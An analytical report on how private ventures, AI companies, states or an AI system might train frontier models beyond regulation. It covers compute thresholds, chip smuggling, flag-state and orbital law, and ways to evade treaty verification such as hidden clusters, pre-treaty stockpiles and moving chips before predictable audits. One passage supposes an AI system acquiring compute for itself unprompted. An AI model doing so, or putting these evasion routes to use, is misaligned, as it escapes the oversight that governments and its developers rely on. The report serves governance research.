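# Which actors could train frontier AI beyond effective regulation, and at what scale

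## What it means to train AI beyond effective regulation

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the means to build them. Some governments now impose legal duties on these companies, and researchers have drafted treaties that would limit or ban the largest projects. The draft treaties in particular assume that someone can monitor large collections of AI chips and switch them off if necessary. A developer with enough chips where no government could find them or act against them would defeat these controls. Whether anyone could do this depends partly on engineering and partly on law, and the answer may differ for a rich individual, a company, a state and an AI system.

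### Training runs and the chips behind them

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. In a training run, software feeds the model data, mostly text, and has it predict the next piece. The software then measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A frontier training run, meaning one at or near the largest scale that leading laboratories use at the time, repeats this over trillions of words on many thousands of chips. The chips must constantly combine their adjustments, so developers usually put them close together with very fast links. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Using the finished model to answer questions is called inference, and it needs far less communication between chips.

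*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why regulators should focus on chips more than on the other ingredients of AI. Development needs data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Data, algorithms and a trained model's weights are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects. A large cluster fills a building and draws a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, and inspectors can count them and work out how much training they allow.

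Very few firms can make the most advanced AI chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of production at about 90%. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a single firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines for such chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need.

Sastry and colleagues concede that the argument has a weakness, since some narrow models could be dangerous at small scale and better algorithms get the same result from fewer chips. Such rules normally apply above a compute threshold, set as an amount of training compute or a cluster size. Treaty drafts set the threshold for a ban anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve to cover the same capabilities, and that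 each reduction brings more actors and smaller buildings under the rule.

### Three conditions and how a run can escape them

Regulation of a training run is effective when some authority can learn of the run, has power over the people and machines that carry it out, and can stop them in time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites about four months as the fastest construction time for a frontier data center so far. If a court rules a year later, the run may be over and copies of the weights may be in several countries.

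Most technical work concerns the first condition and part of the second. Koopmanschap and Barten divide treaty enforcement into keeping new chips from reaching uncontrolled actors, finding hidden chips, and preventing misuse of monitored chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds fall. They don't analyze sovereignty disputes or what happens after someone detects a violation, and both can allow a training run to escape regulation even when everybody knows about it.

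The most obvious way to train AI beyond effective regulation is to keep the training run hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) uses the term "dark compute" for facilities that a state fails to declare. The best real example is of smuggled chips rather than a hidden run. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Evidence from indictments and press investigations accounts for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an inference about what investigators missed. These estimates don't show that anyone has put the chips together in one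 secret cluster.

A training run can also go ahead openly if no authority that objects to it has power over it. Finke imagines a treaty between the NATO members and China, and a state outside it that acquires enough chips for a run at the treaty's limit and starts to build. The members might watch the construction week by week, but the state has made no commitments to them. Companies already have a milder option. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data centers in another jurisdiction to avoid checks that depend on where the hardware is. The home government still has power over the company's staff and assets, provided its law covers conduct abroad.

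In the remaining case, the training run is known and illegal, but the state sheltering it refuses to yield. The nearest precedent is North Korea's nuclear program. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United Nations does not recognize that withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke notes, but North Korea built and tested nuclear weapons anyway.

How often this would happen with AI depends on how much force backs a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote one of the most detailed drafts in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that a coalition led by the United States and China, if both were worried enough, could bring in or suppress every other developer through sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project itself. Finke deliberately makes a more pessimistic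 assumption, that the great powers would keep a treaty mainly because breaking it would damage their reputations. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because Washington and Beijing could probably coerce a small host state if they acted jointly, but it is hard to see who could coerce either of them.

### The law on the high seas and in orbit

The law makes it harder to escape AI rules on the high seas or in outer space than many stories suggest. These places appear in such stories because they are stateless locations, meaning they lie outside every state's territory.

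No state may claim sovereignty over the high seas, but ships have a nationality. A state grants it by registering the ship, which makes that state the ship's flag state. Each state sets its own conditions for registration, though the law of the sea also requires a "genuine link" between state and ship. Apart from exceptions in treaties, only the flag state has jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas. A data center on a Panamanian ship there would operate under Panamanian law. Panama could order it to stop, but another country's navy could not ordinarily board the ship to switch it off. Many flag states run open registries, which accept ships with foreign owners. *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* (2025), a law journal article, reports that old doubts about whether such registries can control distant ships have largely subsided. That finding concerns shipping in general, so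 it is weak evidence about a registry that a wealthy customer has paid not to enforce its rules.

Dropping the flag makes the operator's position worse, because a warship may board a foreign ship on reasonable suspicion that it has no nationality. A ship that sails under two flags and switches between them for convenience may also be treated as having no nationality. The other grounds for boarding include piracy, the slave trade and unauthorized broadcasting, but not AI training. Governments added broadcasting to silence pirate radio stations on ships off their coasts, which suggests that they could add another activity if they cared enough.

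Space law works in a similar way. Its basic text, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, bars states from owning any part of outer space. But Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities there, including those of private companies, whose activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Both articles would apply to an orbital data center, which is one or more satellites that carry AI chips and run them on solar power.

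Several commentators nevertheless describe orbit as a legal vacuum. Vishal Sharma, in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), warns of "Legal Ghost Ships", processors beyond the reach of audits, subpoenas and states' kill switches. Loring (2026), in *When Satellites Think for Themselves*, calls orbit a governance vacuum, mainly because AI rules rely on physical location and a satellite crosses every jurisdiction within a couple of hours. Vale (2026), in *What if AI data centres were put in space?*, a briefing for the European Parliament, instead calls it a "grey zone".

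The treaty's text does not support Sharma's version. The JURIST commentary assigns the duty of supervision in Article VI to the "Launching State", a phrase the article does not contain. This matters because a company can choose a lenient country to launch from, but an American company that does so is still American. Sharma's opening example is SpaceX's application to the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, for a license to operate orbital data centers, which it would hardly need in a legal vacuum. SpaceX's staff and bank accounts are also on the ground, where courts can reach them.

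Lupi and de Sá e Frade, two space lawyers in Lisbon, conclude in *In orbit* (2026) that orbital data centers are "not in a regulatory vacuum" and that jurisdiction begins with the state of registry. In Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), Joseph Yaffe, an executive at the orbital computing company Aetherflux, compares that state to a ship's flag state. Aetherflux would profit from a clear rule, but the comparison is a fair reading of Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty.

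Much of the literature on a regulatory vacuum in orbit is about privacy. LaRivee and Petit (2026), in *In space, everyone can hear you stream*, accept that governments are responsible for the satellites their companies launch, but they find no framework for the data and fear that orbit could become the equivalent of a tax haven for it. Whose privacy law covers a European's records in orbit is a hard question, but it has little bearing on whether the US government could order an American operator to end a training run.

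Some of the worry is justified. Loring is right that nobody can walk into a satellite and inspect it, and the right of visit in Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty covers only installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, not objects in orbit. The treaty also leaves "appropriate State Party" undefined, so two governments could each claim that the other is responsible. And it requires states to supervise only for compliance with the treaty itself, which contains nothing about AI. A state that is content with a training run in orbit therefore has the power to stop it but no duty to. Much then depends, at sea as well as in orbit, on finding a permissive state, one that allows or invites training that other states or a treaty would restrict.

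### What binds a developer in December 2026

As of December 2026, no treaty limits AI training, so every scenario in which someone "violates the treaty" concerns a proposed one. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposal is absent. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue a dialogue on AI when they met in Washington in September 2026, but they signed nothing binding, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026).

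The only binding AI treaty that states have opened for signature is the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than the training of frontier AI. It needs five ratifications to enter into force. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) counts 21 signatures, and a Council of Europe leaflet lists one ratification, by the European Union.

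National and EU laws do bind developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act as an example of a single jurisdiction placing obligations on developers within its borders. The American federal approach is looser. An executive order of June 2, 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme under which companies may show the government certain models before release, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the section creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, though in June the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a draft federal bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Laws unrelated to AI can also apply to a data center, as in the lawsuit over xAI's Colossus.

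Export controls reach further abroad than other AI rules. Since 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted sales to China and some other countries of advanced chips made with American inputs and technology, even if the factory is abroad. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, finds that Chinese buyers keep getting these chips through gaps between jurisdictions. The controls restrict who can have the chips but not what a lawful owner trains on them, so a company in the United States can publicly carry out the largest training run in history without a federal license to train. Developers there have little reason to move training to a ship, but such scenarios become more relevant if the rules tighten.

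### Who might try, and what they would need

Four kinds of actor come up in such scenarios. One is a venture with a billionaire's money behind it. Another is an existing AI company that moves to get away from strict rules. A state might host training in breach of a treaty, or stay outside the treaty and host it legally. And an AI system might acquire computing power for itself, without any person having told it to. They differ a great deal in what they start with. A state has territory and police but may have no chips, while an AI company has chips and expertise but sits inside somebody's jurisdiction. Solving one problem often worsens another, since every extra thousand chips needs more power and leaves more paperwork. The same questions apply to all four:

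- How many AI chips could the actor get, and who could refuse to supply them?
- Where would the electricity come from, and who could cut it off?
- What site would hold the machines, and which state has jurisdiction there?
- Who would do the work? Engineers have passports and families, and their home governments can put pressure on both.
- Who would pay, and through which banks?
- Could the project stay hidden for as long as construction and training take, or would it have to operate openly?
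- Once a powerful government orders it to stop, what protects it from sanctions, seizure or attack?

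## How much compute a scenario has to reach

The number of chips an actor needs depends on what the training run is for. Competing with OpenAI or Google takes as much compute as they use for their frontier models, but an actor who wants a model that a treaty would forbid only has to pass the treaty's compute threshold, which in the strictest draft is about a thousand times lower. So a small group might be able to break a treaty in secret and still be unable to train a frontier model.

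### The current frontier

AI companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, so outsiders estimate it. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings was for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP.

For 2026 models, only rougher estimates are available. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the frontier at about 1.3×10^27 FLOP, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Comments on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, derive a number like this by assuming that a company gave the run 300 MW of capacity, enough for 200,000 H100s, for three months. The 300 MW figure is a guess. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used in frontier runs has grown 5× a year since 2020. At that rate, a successor to Grok 4 would reach about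 5×10^27 FLOP by December 2026, but Grok 4 was unusually large for its time, so the true figure is probably lower. A fair range for a frontier run in late 2026 seems to be 10^27 to 5×10^27 FLOP.

The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which SpaceX has acquired. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

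### From chips to FLOP

The conversion from chips to training compute is a single multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. In training it never sustains that speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilization is the share of peak speed it achieves, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. Over a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip therefore contributes 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6, or about 3.5×10^21 FLOP. In that time about 290 chips pass 10^24 FLOP, and about 290,000 pass 10^27.

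Meta's largest Llama 3 model allows a check on the formula, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its training in unusual detail. Epoch AI estimates from the model's size and the amount of training data that the run took 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s at roughly 40% utilization, and with those inputs the formula gives 68 days. Meta's paper reports on a 54-day stretch of the run, so the formula is in the right range.

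An evader could use fewer chips by training at lower precision or for longer. An H100 runs about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, which halves the number of chips needed, and frontier developers have probably moved to 8-bit training for most of the work. (Epoch AI also counts H100-equivalents at 8-bit speed.) A year-long run needs little more than a quarter of the chips that a 100-day run needs. Companies in a race avoid very long runs because better chips and methods appear in the meantime. A hidden developer would lose less by being slow if a treaty held everyone else back, although a longer run also gives investigators more time to find it.

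### Power and money

100,000 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 130 to 150 MW. Newer chips need less power for the same work. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) describes a site in Texas with about 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 MW, or about 80 MW per 100,000 before cooling.

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the Abilene site at $31.2 billion, or about $31,000 per H100-equivalent. The price per H100-equivalent seems to be about the same at small scale. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts the 2025 cost of 16 H100-equivalents at about $500,000 in its *Summary* of the treaty draft by MIRI researchers Scher and colleagues. At that price, a cluster that reaches 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would cost about $9 billion.

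Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the cost of computing hardware at $25.6 billion per gigawatt, and the total over five years, including buildings, electricity and staff, at $37 to $43 billion per gigawatt. At the power draw of the Abilene chips, that total again comes to $9 or $10 billion for the 10^27 cluster.

An actor who has to avoid the big cloud companies must buy the whole cluster, even for a single training run. A lawful customer could rent the same cluster for 100 days, about a twentieth of its five-year life, for far less money.

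### The limits in laws and treaty drafts

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds in four treaty proposals: the MIRI draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The table lists them alongside the thresholds in three laws as enacted, and converts each threshold using the assumptions above: 16-bit precision, 40% utilization, 100 days, the power draw of H100s and the cost per chip at Abilene.

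| Training compute (FLOP) | What applies above this level | H100s for 100 days | Power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring (MIRI draft) | 3 | 4 kW | $90,000 |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of an existing model (MIRI draft) | 29 | 40 kW | $0.9 million |
| 10^24 | Ban on all training (MIRI draft) | 290 | 0.4 MW | $9 million |
| 10^25 | Ban (Al Ramiah); license (Miotti, Aguirre); duties under the EU's AI Act | 2,900 | 4 MW | $90 million |
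| 10^26 | Duties under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 29,000 | 40 MW | $0.9 billion |
| 10^27 | Ban (Miotti, Aguirre) | 290,000 | 400 MW | $9 billion |

None of the three laws forbids a training run because of its size. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer has to notify the European Commission and then assess and reduce the risks. The two American laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Passing these thresholds mostly means more paperwork, which gives a developer only a weak reason to train in secret.

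The proposed bans set very different thresholds. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous, and they consider a threshold that is too high much worse than one that is too low. Several widely used models already exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24. A cluster for a run of this scale would fit into about three shipping containers and draw far less than the roughly 10 MW at which satellites reliably pick out a data center. Miotti and Aguirre propose 10^27, which only a handful of companies could reach today, using machines that would draw as much power as a small city.

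Some drafts also limit the size or speed of the cluster, and these limits can matter more than the limit on total training compute. The MIRI draft would monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about what a well-funded university lab has. Sixteen H100s would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the banned 10^24. Miotti's proposal caps processing speed at 10^19 FLOP per second, the peak of about 10,000 H100s. A cluster with that peak speed would take almost eight years to reach the limit of 10^27 FLOP, so anyone trying to exceed that total sooner would have to break the speed limit.

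### Links, failures and experiments

Chips training a model together need fast links, without which they would sit idle most of the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips keep fast links among themselves but limit each group's connection to the outside. That connection could carry the text of users' questions and answers, but not the traffic of a training run.

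Decentralised training, in which chips at many separate sites train one model over ordinary networks, would weaken that approach. Scher and Thiergart expect that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. According to Epoch AI, developers have so far trained models across separate campuses only below frontier scale.

Large clusters also break down often. Over the 54 days that Meta's paper covers, the Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 290,000 H100s would have an interruption every ten minutes. These 2024 data come from an early large H100 cluster, and newer systems may well be more reliable.

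Meta nevertheless kept the training running more than 90% of the time, and its engineers had to step in substantially only three times. Software handled the other failures by detecting the fault, excluding the bad machine and resuming from the last saved copy of the model. Dead chips alone would not ruin a short run. Forethought assumes that an orbital data center, where nobody can replace a chip, would lose about 9% of its compute a year, or 2 to 3% in 100 days. An actor with money but little experience would probably have more trouble with the recovery software than with getting spare chips.

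The compute budget also has to cover experiments before the final run, unless somebody else has already published or leaked a training recipe that works. Developers test many recipes at small scale to avoid wasting a large run on a bad one. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into such experiments and other research rather than into the final runs.

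### How better algorithms lower the bar

Better algorithms have already cut compute needs a great deal. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each used at most a quarter of GPT-4's training compute, and both are much better at mathematics and programming. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that pace continued, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 4×10^25 in three years and 5×10^24 in five. The number of H100s needed would fall from 290,000 to 13,000 and then to 1,600.

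The cost falls faster still, because AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. Together, the two trends cut the cost of reaching a fixed capability by about three quarters each year. The cost of a frontier run, however, rises 3.5-fold a year. An outsider who can't keep up with that growth will fall further behind the leading companies every year, but may match their current capabilities surprisingly soon.

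The eight-month figure deserves some caution because it comes from models released up to 2023 and measures how well they predict text, which is an imperfect guide to dangerous skills. Companies also keep many of their improvements secret. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. A hidden developer who relied on published methods might lack them too. A treaty could also slow the decline in the compute needed. The MIRI draft would restrict research that sharply reduces the compute required to train general-purpose AI, though people could still use methods that are already public.

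### Planned sites and inference chips

Counting planned capacity overstates how much compute an actor has now. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the site that Amazon is building for Anthropic in New Carlisle has 1,037 MW in operation and 1,925 MW planned for 2028. The gap is much wider at OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, where Epoch AI projects 2 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028 but only the first 250,000 in December 2026. Counting chips sold can also overstate current compute, because chips take time to install. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 12 million were running if installation takes two quarters.

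Counting inference capacity as training capacity leads to errors of a similar size. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which the formula converts to 6×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than four times Nesov's estimate for a 2026 frontier run. But about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference for its roughly one billion users, and the other half, used for research, also had to cover experiments. Inference chips may also be spread across many sites without the links a training run needs.

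A secret rival would therefore need fewer chips than a frontier company owns, because it would have no customers to serve and could devote nearly every chip to a single run. About 290,000 H100s in one well-connected cluster, or half as many with 8-bit training, would be enough for 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI has several times that number.

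## Where the chips could come from

Land, electricity and engineers are available in many countries, but advanced AI chips come from a handful of suppliers, all of which governments can pressure. Without enough chips, an actor couldn't train a frontier model on a ship, on a satellite or in a friendly host state, so the first question about any scenario is how the actor would get the chips.

### The supply chain

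Nvidia designs most AI chips, and a few other American companies design most of the rest. TSMC makes the processors, mostly on versions of its five-nanometer process. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks only two or three plants support that process. TSMC needs ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to its packaging at comparable scale.

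They also conclude that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. If treaty members lost track of new chips, they could halt all production.

China has a separate, much smaller supply chain, whose main product is Huawei's Ascend chips. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 132,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the total for the five largest designers, against 2.96 million for Nvidia. At that rate, a single project that received every Huawei chip would still need only about seven months to accumulate the 290,000 H100-equivalents that can reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

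### Counting chips and owners

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. They almost certainly mean H100-equivalents, because the total matches Epoch AI's estimate of H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to buyers in China and 3.36 million to everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace all but about a million of these. They use that million as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, but don't give a detailed derivation.

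Chips with no known owner are usually not being hidden. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers ownership from chipmakers' revenue, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, because there is no public register of serial numbers. Its "Other" category includes small cloud companies that never announced their purchases. It also includes some owners whose holdings Epoch AI can estimate with confidence, such as Tesla, because listing them separately would clutter the charts.

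Chips with a known owner can still be in an unknown location. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. The bound of a million also assumes that the large known owners are honest, so it may not hold if a government decides to hide chips belonging to companies on its territory.

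These counts are a year old. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, estimates that capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022. If that continued, the world had roughly 60 million H100-equivalents by December 2026. If about 5% were still unaccounted for, that would be 3 million. Much of the growth probably went to owners who are easy to identify, since Epoch AI finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own about two-thirds of the total.

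### How much smuggling there has been

Chip diversion means moving AI chips to a buyer or country that export rules do not allow. Detailed estimates exist only for diversion to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, though this figure is less certain than its precision suggests.

The firmest part is a list of cases from indictments and press investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involves a college student with six older chips, and the two largest make up nearly 90% of the total. In one, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed's missing chips account for another 111,000.

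The true total could be lower or higher than this list suggests. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers there, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips arrived. But the list also omits every shipment that prosecutors and journalists missed, and Epoch AI thinks this omission is almost certainly the larger error.

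Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and blended the results. For the first estimate, it discounted the listed allegations for error and then scaled them up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. This figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. Nobody has measured that share, and Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

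The second estimate starts from sales in China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use such sellers. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips. The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but each range spans about a factor of ten, so the ranges would have overlapped even if one estimate were badly wrong.

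For a hidden training run, the size of individual schemes matters more than their combined size. If someone had kept all the hardware from the alleged Supermicro scheme together, it could have performed about 5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, as much as it took to train Grok 4. Nobody alleges that it was kept together. According to the indictment, most of the servers went to China through a network of brokers. Known resale deals within China are far smaller, typically a few hundred to a few thousand chips.

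Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, which also gives smugglers to China an advantage that a private group elsewhere would lack. They can advertise, and journalists counted dozens of sellers in online marketplaces. The trade would change greatly if China joined a treaty and closed that market, where buyers already pay up to twice the original price.

### Enforcement in late 2026

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee the chips travel inside complete computers, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He blamed a "very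 complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

That settles whether smuggling happens, but it doesn't narrow Epoch AI's range. House investigators had questioned Huang in private two days earlier. According to their summary, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times (PBS News, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026). The Senate committee has also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the export controls, in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

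Congress may soon tighten export controls on chips. On the day of the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three such bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. As of December 5, the bills are not yet law. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The US government still allows sales of the older H200 to China case by case.

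The Chip Security Act matters more for hidden clusters, because it is meant to show where chips go after the sale. Within a year of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to be covered by a security mechanism that can reveal whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be an inspection of the site, a statement by the company or a location signal from the chip itself. To check a chip's location by signal, a server at a known place usually sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

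The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade group, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more optimistic in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says the company's representatives said they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

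Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose a single mechanism, which could be "periodic" audits. An owner who can predict the date of an audit can move chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports this reading.

The same text covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It apparently would not cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner, or one that never leaves the United States. A location check also would not show what a chip is computing, so it would not stop Chinese companies from training models in foreign data centers, which current rules generally allow.

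### How many chips would escape a treaty

A treaty would give inspectors far more power than export officials have now, but some chips would still escape detection. In a post defending its treaty draft, MIRI is optimistic that governments could find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. The post acknowledges that nobody knows how many they would miss, and offers a guess of 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. Owners might hide chips before the treaty starts, or someone might buy up gaming chips and modify them, though the post says inspectors would probably notice the second method.

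At about 3.5×10^21 FLOP per chip over 100 days, the guess converts as follows:

10,000 chips × 3.5×10^21 ≈ 3.5×10^25 FLOP

500,000 chips × 3.5×10^21 ≈ 1.7×10^27 FLOP

The upper figure is within the likely range for a frontier run in late 2026. Even the lower figure is 35 times the 10^24 FLOP threshold at which MIRI's draft would ban training. Both figures assume that one actor holds all the missing chips and can connect them. If 100 owners each hid 5,000 chips, each could exceed the ban threshold within a week, though none could get near the frontier.

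The guess may well be too low for a treaty signed now. Its upper end is less than 1% of the 60 million H100-equivalents that probably exist today. It is also below Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips already smuggled into China, though many of those would come under inspection if China joined the treaty and declared them honestly. Governments will have more chips to find if they sign later.

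### Wear and obsolescence

MIRI expects the hidden stock to shrink over time as chips burn out, but knows of no good estimate of how long that takes. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. That range may partly reflect owners replacing chips that still work, and a hidden developer would have no newer chips to replace them with. At the 9% annual loss that Forethought assumes for chips in orbit, about three-quarters of a stock would remain after three years and half after seven. A hoarder could also keep spare chips switched off, which should slow their wear.

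Wear would hardly affect someone who started training soon after the treaty took effect, since 100 days is short compared with any of these lifespans. The chips would probably also be fairly new. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that sales grow so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the world's stock.

Obsolescence helps enforcement even less. In a race, an old stock of chips loses value because rivals get better ones, and at the recent growth rate 500,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 2.5% of the world's compute to under 1% in a year. If a treaty stopped everyone else from adding chips, the stock would keep its rank. Better algorithms could even make it more useful. If the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, algorithms would improve about eleven times as fast as chips wore out at 9% a year. Chip limits alone probably wouldn't stop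 that progress, because about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide, according to MIRI. Wear would therefore reduce the danger only if a treaty also held back research, or if hidden chips failed much sooner than expected.

### Which actors could use which source

A billionaire's venture or an AI company in the United States can buy its chips today, but not quietly at frontier scale, because 290,000 H100-equivalents is about a tenth of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Once a treaty or law banned the sale, governments would have only a few sellers to police, and a private actor would need to have bought its chips before the ban.

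Stockpiling chips before a treaty looks like the best option for anyone who can plan ahead, because buying them is still legal then. AI companies, cloud companies and states that already own large clusters have the biggest head start, but they also have the most records to hide and employees to keep quiet. A state could order its own officials not to investigate, whereas a company would need its government's help or a lot of luck.

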